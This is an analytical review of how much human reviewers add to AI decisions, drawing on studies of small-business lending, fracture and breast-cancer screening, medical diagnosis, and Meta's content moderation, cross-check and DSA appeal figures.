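Loan officers, like judges who overrule risk scores, sometimes learn things that the algorithm doesn't have. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

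Despite the officers' extra information, the roughly 18,500 loans they approved in 2024 earned an average of 13,153 yuan each, less than the estimated 13,377 yuan the same loans would have earned on the AI's terms. The officers did better than the AI on 52% of the loans, but a few large losses pulled down their average.

The officers' notes help explain the variation. They added more value when they recorded information such as a borrower's relationships with suppliers or a relative's willingness to help with repayments. They added less when they were probably tired, when the application was complex or when they had a personal connection to the borrower. Fatigue and complexity together explained more of the variation than the extra information did. These findings support the idea that extra information helps, but suggest that reviewers' weaknesses can cancel the benefit.

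The overall comparison is less reliable than these patterns. It assumes that the AI would have made the loans in the sample on its own suggested terms, although it had recommended rejecting 61% of them. The sample also excludes applications that the officers refused, so the comparison leaves out any losses those refusals prevented. The company had brought officers back partly because its AI, which previously decided alone, was rejecting too many applicants after regulators capped interest rates. The study therefore cannot show whether the company was better off with the officers.

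Chen and colleagues also describe an earlier field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta on trade credit, which lets businesses pay for goods later. The experimenters gave half of the lenders more freedom to depart from a machine's recommendations, and those lenders reduced their credit risk more than the others did. The benefit was greatest for private clients without social media accounts, about whom the machine may have had less information. This fits the explanation well, but the experiment compared lenders with more and less discretion and didn't test having no human reviewer at all.

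### When different mistakes do not lead to better decisions

A reviewer who can find errors that the AI misses may still not improve the final result. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) examined X-rays taken at one hospital in February 2024, when radiologists could consult an AI if they wished. A specialist's separate reading provided the right answers. Each fracture and each normal examination counted as one case, for a total of 1,143. The numbers of misses and false alarms below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

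| | AI alone | Radiologists with optional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (of 1,143 cases) | 1,075 (94.1%) | 1,067 (93.4%) |
| Misses (of 567 fractures) | 37 | 57 |
| False alarms (of 576 normal cases) | 31 | 19 |

The radiologists had 12 fewer false alarms than the AI but missed 20 more fractures. On these figures, their reports were better than the AI's output only if a false alarm did at least 1.7 times as much harm as a miss, which is unlikely in emergency care. But the difference in misses was barely statistically significant. When the researchers counted patients instead of individual fractures, the radiologists and the AI were each right for 96.5% of them.

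The radiologists had some skill that the AI lacked. They found 37 fractures that the AI missed, while it found 57 that they missed, and the totals imply that almost no fracture was missed by both. Reporting a fracture whenever either found one would have caught nearly all 567, with between 31 and 50 false alarms. The true number of shared misses may be higher, because an expert reviewed the disagreements again when deciding the correct answers.

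The hospital did not record when the radiologists consulted the AI, so the study doesn't show why they did not use more of its correct findings. They may have dismissed the 57 fractures it found or never looked at its output. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of a first human reviewer, because a trainee read each X-ray and a specialist then verified the reading. It compares an AI alone with an AI available to two people.

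Radiologists who do look at an AI's output may still use it badly. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study by Alex Moehring and colleagues in which access to an AI did not improve the average performance of hundreds of radiologists, even though the AI alone did better than about three-quarters of them. The AI alone would probably have done better than most of them did with its help.

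The radiologists took account of the AI's predictions but gave them too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also double-counted information that both they and the AI had. Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker AI could sometimes lead to better joint decisions if it used information the radiologist did not already have.

A smaller trial from 2024, described in the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, found a similar gap in general medicine. Researchers randomly gave some of 50 doctors access to a language model while they worked through written cases. Median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

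Combining separate judgements can avoid some of these problems. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI systems were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone, because the two tended to make different errors. This supports the explanation that people help when they have different strengths from the AI, but the benefit came from combining diagnoses, not from giving one doctor the final say.

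Other attempts to combine human and AI answers have gained much less. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested members of the public and the model GPT-5-mini on questions about specialist knowledge, long documents and deception. The AI was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the majority answer of a group of people. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Software that used each source's confidence to choose between the two answers was right 69.3% of the time, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Experts might have corrected more of the AI's errors, particularly on the specialist questions.

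In a larger experiment, people came closer to the AI's accuracy. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions and examples of unsafe or deceptive AI behaviour. Three people judged each item and their most common answer counted, so the results are for small groups, not single reviewers. The groups were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong, so choosing the right source every time would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. But the software methods the researchers tried for this did slightly worse on average than the better source alone.

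Groups without help were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, but groups that saw three possible answers from Sonnet were right on only 20.6%, a pattern consistent with automation bias. On the items Sonnet got right, the groups that saw its suggestions were about 84% accurate, 7.3 percentage points higher than the groups without help. Shi and colleagues caution that comparing these groups does not prove that the suggestions caused the differences.

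If the groups that saw the suggestions had the final say over Sonnet's answers, they would correct about 21% of its wrong answers and make about 16% of its right answers wrong. At those rates, review would reduce errors only if the AI was wrong more than 44% of the time, but Sonnet was wrong about 35% of the time. Out of 1,000 items, Sonnet alone would get about 347 wrong. The reviewers would leave about 276 of those errors uncorrected and introduce about 107 new ones, for a total of about 383. A second reviewer would need to correct at least 36 more errors than they introduced to match the AI alone.

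## What does a second radiologist add, with and without AI?

Breast screening provides the best measurements of what a second human reviewer adds, because many programmes record both radiologists' verdicts and later learn which women had cancer. In several recent studies an AI read the same scans, so researchers can also estimate how much the second radiologist adds when AI does part of the work.

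### Two radiologists and no AI

In the Dutch study described earlier, *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, 866 cancers were known by the next screening round, two years later. The first radiologist had found 616 of them and missed 250. The second caught 82 of those missed cancers, about a third.

The first radiologist found 71% of the 866 cancers and missed 250. The second caught 82 of those, or 33%. An equally good reader whose errors were unrelated to the first's would have caught 71% of them, or about 178. If two readers are equally able, the second catches a share p(1 − r) of the first's misses, where p is the share of cancers each reader finds and r is the correlation between their errors. With p at 0.71 and the second reader's share at 0.33, r is about 0.54.

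Cancers that were invisible at screening inflate this correlation, because both radiologists miss them and each counts as a shared error. Such a tumour may not have formed yet or may leave no trace on the image. Of the 866 cancers, 162 were interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. If half of those were invisible at screening, the first radiologist caught 78% of the visible cancers, the second caught 49% of the remainder, and the correlation falls to about 0.38. Leaving out all 162 brings it to roughly zero, but that excludes too many, since both radiologists probably overlooked some visible tumours. Under any of these assumptions, the second radiologist found 82 cancers that the first missed. The correlation matters more to a programme considering a third reader, who could find only the visible cancers that the first two missed.

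The two radiologists overlapped even more in their false alarms. The first wrongly flagged 2,312 women, or 2.4% of those without cancer. A second reader with the same false-alarm rate and unrelated errors would have added about 2,260, but the actual second reader added 530, which implies a correlation of about 0.77 between their false alarms. One possible reason is that both could see whether the radiographer who took the images thought the woman needed a recall.

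The clinics recalled every woman whom either radiologist flagged, so no arbitration reduced these numbers. The second radiologist added 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with 3.8 per cancer for the first. Of the women whom only the second radiologist recalled, 69% had further imaging without a biopsy, compared with 59% of the first radiologist's recalls, so many of the extra false alarms were fairly mild. The extra cancers tended to be less aggressive. Of the 61 that were invasive, 59% had the lowest grade, compared with 40% of the first radiologist's invasive cancers. Some might never have caused harm, so 82 extra diagnoses may overstate the medical benefit.

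An earlier Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009), found a smaller gain across 106,093 screenings from 2003 to 2006. One radiologist caught 63.9% of cancers, and adding a second raised this to 68.6%. The second radiologist found only 37, or 13%, of the cancers the first had missed, and after discussion the two dismissed one cancer that the first had flagged. The net gain was 36 cancers, with 97 more false alarms.

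These radiologists worked with film and recalled far fewer women (1.2% after one reading, compared with 3.0% in the later study). The second radiologist could also see the first one's verdict, although they were supposed to decide before looking. Either difference could have reduced the gain. Recalling every woman whom either radiologist flagged would have added only 25 recalls and detected two more cancers, so the discussions made little difference.

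The gain also depended on who the second reader was. Working alone, the eight radiologists each found between 51.5% and 75.0% of cancers, and years of screening experience did not explain the differences. The two breast specialists among them found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader caught. A programme that pairs radiologists by availability may therefore get a large gain on some scans and almost none on others.

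In the study by Duijm and colleagues, two radiographers working together also read each scan. They flagged 87 cancers that the first radiologist had missed, more than twice as many as the second radiologist found, but they also added roughly 680 false alarms. With the radiographers reading the scans and every flag leading to a recall, a second radiologist would have added only 13 cancers.

### Double reading outside mammography

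*Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) collected 46 studies of other kinds of scan. Rates of disagreement between the two readings ranged from 0.4% to 22%, but not every disagreement corrects an error, and many corrections don't affect care. In one study of CT scans from cancer patients, the second radiologist strongly disagreed with the first report in 17% of cases, and doctors changed the treatment in 3%.

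A few of the studies checked the readings of one radiologist and of two against a known answer. The table shows three of these studies alongside the Dutch mammograms. The last two columns are calculations that assume the readers are equally good and, for the three other kinds of scan, that a scan counted as flagged if either reader flagged it.

| Scan | Found by one reader | Found by two | False-alarm rate, one reader → two | Share of first reader's misses caught | Implied error correlation |
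|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch mammograms, 2013–2015 | 71% | 81% | 2.4% → 2.9% | 33% | 0.54 |
| Dutch mammograms, 2003–2006 | 64% | 69% | 0.8% → 0.9% | 13% | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays (lung cancer) | 33% | 46% | 8% → 13% | 19% | 0.41 |
| Chest CT (lung nodules) | 64% | 79% | Not given | 42% | 0.35 |
| Breast MRI | 80% | 91% | 12% → 19% | 55% | 0.31 |

The three correlations from outside mammography are close to one another and lower than the Dutch ones. Those studies may have contained fewer invisible problems, since a nodule usually has to show up on some scan before researchers can count it. Two of the studies were small. One used 100 chest X-rays, and the other used scans from nine patients with 457 nodules in total. In the nodule study, adding a third reader raised the share of nodules found to 87%, while three independent readers would be expected to find 95%.

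When two radiologists read the chest X-rays together instead of separately, they found only 37% of the cancers, but their false-alarm rate stayed at 8%. Discussing each case from the start removed most of the benefit of adding a second radiologist, along with the extra false alarms.

The review also covers second readings by specialists in the relevant part of the body. In two studies, the specialist's reading was more accurate than the first in 84% and 90% of the cases where a diagnosis was later confirmed. This fits the Dutch finding about breast specialists, but in the other 10% to 16% of cases the second reading was no better or was worse.

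### Adding radiologists to an AI

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a trial with 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Lunit, which makes the AI, helped fund the trial. Two radiologists and the AI each read every mammogram without seeing the others' verdicts. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. Because every mammogram had all three readings, the researchers could calculate the results for different combinations of readers. A false recall here means recalling a woman in whom doctors then found no cancer.

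| Who reads the scan | Scans sent to discussion | Cancers found | False recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 3,162 | 246 | 615 |
| AI and one radiologist | 4,972 | 261 | 1,295 |
| AI and two radiologists | 6,002 | 269 | 1,447 |
| Two radiologists, no AI | 4,104 | 250 | 1,379 |

Subtracting one row from another gives the effect of each added reader:

| Added reader | Extra discussions | Extra cancers | Extra false recalls | False recalls per extra cancer |
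|---|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist, over an AI | 1,810 | 15 | 680 | 45 |
| Second radiologist, over an AI and a radiologist | 1,030 | 8 | 152 | 19 |
| AI, over two radiologists | 1,898 | 19 | 68 | 3.6 |

The middle row shows what a second radiologist adds to an AI and one radiologist. The second radiologist read 55,581 scans and found eight more cancers, or about one for every 6,900 scans. Six of the eight were invasive, and one was larger than two centimetres or had spread to the lymph nodes. The second reading also led to 152 more false recalls but only three more biopsies of harmless tissue, so further imaging was enough to reassure nearly all of these women. Eight is a small count, and by chance alone it could plausibly be four or fifteen in another trial of the same size.

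The last two rows both end with the same three readers, two radiologists and the AI. They would detect 19 fewer cancers without the AI and eight fewer without the second radiologist. The AI also accounted for fewer than half as many false recalls as the second radiologist, although it sent almost twice as many scans to discussion.

However, even in the "AI alone" row, no woman was recalled until two radiologists had discussed her scan. They could see the AI's score and the areas it had marked, and they dismissed 2,301 of the 3,162 scans it flagged. Recalling all 3,162 women would have led to 2,916 false recalls instead of 615. Because the "AI alone" row already includes this large human contribution, the table measures the effect of adding radiologists to the initial reading, not of adding people to a fully automatic system.

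The radiologists in the discussion also had information that they would lack in a programme where no human read the scans first. When only the AI had flagged a scan, they knew that two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious in it. Dembrower and colleagues think this made them more likely to dismiss the AI's flags. Without those earlier readings, they might have recalled more women, finding more cancers but also causing more false recalls.

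The trial could not count every missed cancer, because only women recalled after the discussion could go on to a biopsy. The 269 cancers therefore exclude any that all three readers missed or that were dismissed in the discussion, which makes it impossible to calculate an error correlation like the Dutch one.

### How the discussion treated the AI's flags

In 2025 the Swedish group published a follow-up on 54,991 women from the trial that compared what happened after different readers flagged a mammogram. The percentages below are from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and the counts are from Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

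| Who flagged the scan | Share recalled after discussion | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% (86 of 1,886) | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% (263 of 1,858) | 3.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% (244 of 632) | 25% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% (360 of 629) | 2.5% |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% |

After discussion, radiologists recalled women about three times as often when one radiologist had flagged the scan as when only the AI had. Yet 19 cancers were found after flags from the AI alone and nine after flags from one radiologist, from almost the same number of scans. The researchers suggest that radiologists relied less on the AI than on a colleague. If so, the trial underestimates how many cancers the AI could help to find.

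That interpretation is plausible, but the figures do not establish it. If only the AI flagged a scan, two radiologists had not flagged it, whereas if only one radiologist flagged a scan, the other radiologist and the AI had not. Someone who gave all three readers equal weight would treat these cases alike, but someone who trusted radiologists more than the AI would not. According to AuntMinnie, the researchers also acknowledge that the AI may have flagged signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. The high cancer rate among the 86 recalled women does not mean that the 1,800 dismissed scans contained many more cancers, because the discussion may have picked out the most suspicious scans. Counting interval cancers in the dismissed group would be a better test.

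The follow-up also helps explain why the first radiologist appeared to cause so many more false recalls than the second. When both radiologists flagged a scan and the AI did not, discussion led to 360 recalls, and only nine of those women had cancer. The trial's calculation attributes all these recalls to the first radiologist, because their flag alone was enough to send the scan to discussion. But the people in the discussion knew a second radiologist agreed. Had only one radiologist flagged the scans, they might have recalled fewer of these women and perhaps missed some of the nine cancers. The figures of 680 and 152 false recalls therefore probably overstate the first radiologist's effect and understate the second's.

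### The second radiologist with and without AI in the same women

A German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), allows a more direct comparison. Two of ten radiologists and an AI independently read mammograms from 15,356 women. As in Sweden, if any reader flagged a case, radiologists discussed it as a group and could see the AI's results. With all three readers, screening found 115 cancers.

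An average radiologist alone would have found 88 of these, and two radiologists found 105. The AI alone would have found 102, and the AI with an average radiologist about 110. Subtraction again gives the contribution of each added reader:

| Added reader | Extra cancers | Extra false recalls | False recalls per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second radiologist, no AI | 17 | 178 | 10 |
| First radiologist, over an AI | 8 | 272 | 34 |
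| Second radiologist, over an AI and a radiologist | 5 | 129 | 26 |
| AI, over two radiologists | 10 | 139 | 14 |

With the AI in place, the second radiologist added about five cancers instead of 17. The second radiologist was just as skilled in both cases, but the AI had already flagged most of the cancers they would otherwise have added. The number of false recalls they added also fell, but by much less, so each extra cancer came with about two and a half times as many false recalls.

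The figure of five cancers is an estimate, because Lehnen and colleagues averaged the results of ten radiologists to create a hypothetical single reader, which they call an unreal but pragmatic simplification. The difference between the AI with one radiologist and the AI with two could also be due to chance. Radiologists learned the AI's decisions during the discussions, which may have influenced how they read later scans. The study also did not follow patients long enough to find interval cancers, so its 115 cancers exclude those that everyone missed.

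A simple count also treats all cancers alike. The AI missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, including four of a fast-growing type called triple-negative. One of these was in a 65-year-old woman. The AI gave her scan a very low score, and only one of her two radiologists spotted the cancer. If the hospital had replaced a radiologist with the AI, her diagnosis would have depended on which radiologist remained. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a slower-growing type. But four triple-negative cancers are too few to show that radiologists are generally better at finding dangerous tumours. Across all the faster-growing types, the average radiologist found 36 of 40 cancers and the AI found 35.

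Changing the AI's settings might provide some of what the second radiologist does. Lehnen and colleagues calculated that a different rule for flagging scans would have raised the AI's own total from 102 cancers to 107, with 536 more scans going to discussion. Radiologists had already found those five extra cancers, so the overall total would have stayed the same, but there would have been fewer for a second person to add. The researchers devised the rule after seeing which cancers the AI had missed, so it may do less well on new scans.

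### Replacing the second radiologist with AI

Researchers more often test whether an AI can replace the second radiologist. That was the main comparison in the Swedish trial, where an AI and one radiologist found 261 cancers with 1,295 false recalls, while two radiologists found 250 with 1,379. The result supports the replacement, but it does not measure how much the second radiologist adds, because the comparison both adds an AI and removes a radiologist. MASAI, the randomised Swedish trial described earlier, does not isolate the second radiologist's contribution either, and its AI also helped radiologists read the scans, as The ASCO Post's *Interval cancer rate with AI supported mammography screening* explains.

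*AI-assisted radiologists vs. standard double reading for rib fracture detection* (Sun, Fan and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation. At a Chinese hospital, a junior and a senior radiologist had originally read each of the CT scans from 243 patients with chest injuries. Years later, the same junior radiologists read the scans again, with an AI in place of the senior colleague. They identified 94% of the patients with fractures, up from 69% in the original double reading. Some of that rise may come from the radiologists' extra years of experience. Many of the fractures were also old, and a busy emergency radiologist may have had little reason to report them the first time.

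In the rib study, the AI alone found 510 fractured ribs with 19 false alarms. Adding a junior radiologist as the first human reviewer raised the number found to 526 and cut the false alarms to one. Unlike most of the reviewers in the lending and general question-answering experiments, the radiologists reduced both kinds of error.

The most detailed test of replacing the second reader with AI in breast screening comes from England. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. Google, which made the AI, employs some of the researchers. One arm used the original verdicts of both human readers, and the other replaced the second reader's verdict with the AI's. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases from both arms under each centre's usual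 rules. The study counted 723 cancers, including those that appeared up to 39 months after the scan. The cancer counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged before arbitration | 403 | 473 |
| Cancers recalled after arbitration | 347 | 356 |
| False-alarm rate before arbitration | 8.7% | 11.8% |
| False-alarm rate after arbitration | 3.5% | 3.2% |
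| Cases needing arbitration | 3,449 | 5,283 |

Replacing the second human reader with the AI added 70 cancers before arbitration, but only nine after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the cancers lost at arbitration had also been missed by the original readers and came to light later. They could have been found up to three years earlier if the arbitrators had accepted the AI's findings.

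They often had good reason. The arbitrators wrongly dismissed 93 cancers that the AI had flagged, but they also correctly dismissed 2,307 of its false alarms, about 25 for each cancer. Experts had recorded the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93. In 36 of these, the AI had marked the wrong place, so its flag was right only by luck. In another 20, it had marked the cancer along with other areas that were harmless. In 24, it had marked the cancer and nothing else, and the arbitrators still dismissed it. (The last four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had located only one.)

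Seeing no change from earlier mammograms may have wrongly reassured the arbitrators in some of these cases. Three-quarters of the 93 women had previous images, which the arbitrators could compare with the new ones and the AI could not. Extra information may therefore not always help a reviewer improve on an AI, since it can lead them to dismiss real cancers as well as false alarms. The arbitrators' limited trust in the AI may also have mattered. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 said they only "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options.

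The replacement halved the number of initial readings by humans but increased the number of arbitrations by 53%. Total reading time fell by about 40% if one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings, as Warren and colleagues assume. The centres would still need two people to read the 8.7% of original cases that the AI could not process.

A larger companion paper, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), tested the same AI on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services. It did not include arbitration, but estimated that replacing the second reader with the AI would raise cancer detection by 18% to 20%, depending on the centre's arbitration rules. The London results suggest that most of such a gain could disappear once people discuss the disputed cases.

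In the companion paper, the two original readers together detected 40 cancers that the first reader and the AI would both have missed. A second radiologist would therefore have added about 3.4 cancers per 10,000 women to those found by one radiologist and the AI, though arbitration might have removed some. The equivalent figures are 1.4 per 10,000 in the Swedish trial and 3.3 in the German study. Without AI, a second radiologist added about 11 per 10,000 in the German study, and 8.3 and 3.4 in the two Dutch ones. The countries differ in how often they screen women and how readily they recall them, so the comparison within the German study is the most reliable. Of the 40 British cancers, 35 were invasive or high-grade, so the few cancers that a second radiologist would add are not all harmless.

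These estimates also depend on the threshold at which the AI flags a scan, and a threshold that works on old images may not work on new ones. Kelly and colleagues ran the AI in the background at 12 London screening sites in 2023 and 2024, using thresholds based on scans from around 2016. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. Stricter thresholds reduced the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%. An AI that flags more scans usually leaves fewer cancers for a second radiologist to find, but it also gives arbitrating radiologists many more false alarms to dismiss.

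## What do second reviews and appeals correct in content moderation?

Content moderators decide which posts a social media platform removes. Whether a post attacks a group or mocks the people who attack it, for example, is a matter of judgement, so a platform can check one moderator's decision only by asking someone else. In breast screening, by contrast, a tissue test or a later diagnosis usually shows which reader was right. Platforms do, however, publish how many decisions they reverse, and outside bodies now publish how often they disagree with the platforms.

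### From a flag to an outside ruling

According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), software usually compares a post with material that Meta has already banned and estimates how likely the post is to break a rule. The software may then remove the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a human moderator. Users can also report posts. Between January and June 2025, Facebook removed 23,800,120 posts and other non-advertising items in the European Union (EU), and software alone made 19,339,681 of those removals (81%).

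In some cases Meta asks for further reviews before it removes content. After a removal, the person who posted can appeal to Meta, and someone who reported a post can appeal if Meta leaves it up. A user who loses an appeal may be able to go to the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to rule on its decisions. People in the EU can also take a platform to an independent dispute body under the Digital Services Act (DSA), or to court.

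An appeal adds a second person if a moderator made the original decision, but it may be the first time a person looks at the post if software made it. Meta's appeal figures combine both kinds of appeal.

A second review before removal can prevent a mistake, while an appeal can only correct one afterwards, if somebody contests it. Both can come too late, because posts get most of their views soon after they appear. A harmful post may reach most of its audience while it waits for a second review, and a harmless post that Meta restores a week later may have missed most of its potential readers.

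Meta has also rechecked some removals without waiting for an appeal. In one case, the Oversight Board learned that Meta had queued a removed post for a recheck, but no moderator ever reviewed it. In mid-2022, fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers handled the queue alongside other work, and Meta's software had given other posts higher priority.

### Requiring more than one reviewer

To reduce mistaken removals, Meta announced in January 2025 that it would require several reviewers to agree before some removals and would get a second opinion from a large language model before others. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes, excluding large spam attacks.

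According to the same report, mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. By August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the fall at more than 75%.

These figures can't show how much the extra reviewers contributed, because Meta made other changes over the same period. It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the confidence that other systems needed before removing a post, and relaxed some of its rules. It also began to wait more often for a user's report before acting on less serious violations.

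Some of these changes would reduce the number of mistakes even if decisions were no more accurate. If a platform gets 150 of 1,000 removals wrong, then cuts removals to 500 with the same error rate, its mistakes fall to 75. Meta reported fewer removals across a range of policies in early 2025, along with fewer appeals and fewer restored posts.

Misses also increased in at least one category as false alarms fell. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to about 0.09% in the first quarter. Meta attributed this partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes and partly to people sharing more of this content. Requiring several reviewers to agree before a removal would increase misses, but so would the higher thresholds.

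Comparing posts that had several reviews with posts that had one would not solve the problem either. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* (2024) describes Dynamic Multi Review, which sends a post to more moderators to get a majority decision. The number of reviews depends on how widely the post is spreading and how much harm it might do, so the posts with the most reviews are not typical. A fairer test would randomly assign flagged posts to one reviewer or two and have a separate panel judge all the decisions. A company that removes millions of items a day would have enough cases for such a trial.

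Adding human reviewers also cannot prevent mistaken removals that no human sees beforehand. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in late 2025.

The value of the language model's second opinion is just as hard to isolate. Meta is now replacing many human reviews with language models. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the models have taken over roughly half of human moderation requests, and Meta plans to exceed 90% for some types of content. Meta says the models make 13% fewer errors than people in its tests and catch 10% more violations. For posts that solicit sex, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that AI caught more than twice as many violations as people, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

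These tests compare AI with people. They don't measure how much a person improves on the AI, or the AI on a person.

### Cross-check and its delays

Meta's cross-check programme, which began in 2013, gives certain posts more human review before Meta removes them. In October 2021, about 660,000 users, pages and other entities were on its lists. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022, examined how the programme worked.

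When software or a moderator flagged a post by someone on the lists, a regional team reviewed it again. If that team also found a violation, the post went to a specialist team, and sometimes on to lawyers, policy staff or senior executives. A post could go through five reviews, including the first, before Meta removed it. If any reviewer found no violation, the review ended and the post stayed up. Requiring every reviewer to agree makes wrongful removals less likely but leaves more violating posts up.

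Posts also stayed visible while they waited for a final decision, which took more than five days on average, about 12 days for posts from the United States, and 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. In a case disclosed by a whistleblower, a famous footballer posted a video with intimate images of another person without consent. It had 56 million views before Meta removed it, and the company blamed the delay on a backlog of reviews.

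Access to these reviews was unequal. The United States and Canada accounted for 42% of the posts reviewed through the lists but only 9% of Facebook's monthly users. Meta had clear criteria for adding governments and business partners to the lists, but no comparable system for finding the journalists and human rights defenders whose posts it might wrongly remove.

The specialist team that reviewed posts by people on the lists could also make exceptions that ordinary moderators could not, for example for newsworthy posts. So when the specialists reversed a decision, the first moderator may still have applied the available rules correctly. Only about 0.01% of the content that Meta's systems identified for action reached reviewers who could make such exceptions.

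In 2021 Meta added a second route into cross-check that was open to everyone. Software ranked flagged posts by several factors, including the chance that the flag was wrong, and moderators reviewed as many as they had time for. They reversed about 80% of the original decisions in early 2022 and about 70% that spring. These rates don't apply to ordinary removals, because the ranking favored likely mistakes.

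If nobody reached a post within two to four days, Meta applied the original decision. If 1,000 posts left the queue this way and reviewers would have reversed 70% of those decisions too, Meta would have wrongly acted on 700 posts that its own system had picked out for checking. The real figure may be lower, since the posts that moderators didn't reach had lower priority.

Meta told the Oversight Board that it wanted a high overturn rate, which it called "the efficacy rate of the cross-check system". But a reviewer could reach a rate of 100% by approving every post, including every violation. The Board found no evidence that Meta tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones, so neither the correction rate nor the harm rate of these extra reviewers is known. Meta has since promised time limits for reviews and more reviewers who speak the relevant language.

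### What happens when users appeal

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users challenge moderation decisions and to publish the results. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

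Facebook's EU figures for the first half of 2025 show how much the picture depends on the denominator:

| Original decision | Decisions | Appeals | Reversed | Share of appeals reversed | Share of all decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post removed | 23,800,120 | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 34.9% | 3.3% |
| Marketplace listing removed | 10,088,825 | 141,491 | 11,558 | 8.2% | 0.1% |
| Account closed | 108,743,431 | 3,802,328 | 861,537 | 22.7% | 0.8% |
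| Reported post left up | Not given | 1,942,363 | 190,252 | 9.8% | Not known |

The last column is approximate, because some of the appeals and reversals concern decisions from before January 2025.

The share of removals that users appeal also differs greatly between policies. Users appealed 21% of Facebook's removals for hateful conduct but fewer than 3% of those for cybersecurity, perhaps because only people with a very strong case bothered to appeal the latter. Facebook reversed 22,804 of the 197,216 appealed removals for hateful conduct (12%) and 38,730 of the 41,393 for cybersecurity (94%). This difference doesn't show that the cybersecurity removals were far less accurate, because Facebook restored almost exactly the same share of all the posts it removed under each policy, about 2.5%.

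Meta also publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of all automated actions that it later reverses. Across Facebook and Instagram, the rate was 4.1%. In a separate breakdown by language for Facebook posts, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The software may work less well in some languages, or speakers of some languages may appeal more often. Meta calls the measure only a rough indicator of accuracy, since some restored posts did break the rules and Meta never restores some posts it wrongly removed.

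The choice of denominator can change the result even more when the numbers are smaller. *Appeals by Reporters*, published by Tumblr's owner, Automattic, lists 153 appeals by people whose reports had not led to the result they wanted. The company approved one, rejected eight and classed 144 as invalid. Its overturn rate was therefore 0.7% of all appeals, or 11% of the valid ones.

### Outside reviewers and default decisions

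Appeals Centre Europe is one of the independent bodies that hear disputes under the DSA. It began with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. When its staff could see the content, they disagreed with the platform in most cases:

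| Platform's decision | Cases reviewed | Overturned on the merits |
|---|---|---|
| Post removed | 591 | 306 (52%) |
| Post left up | 2,160 | 1,350 (63%) |
| Account suspended | 132 | 45 (34%) |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 1,714 (59%) |

The first three rows add up the figures for the largest platforms, so they fall slightly short of the total.

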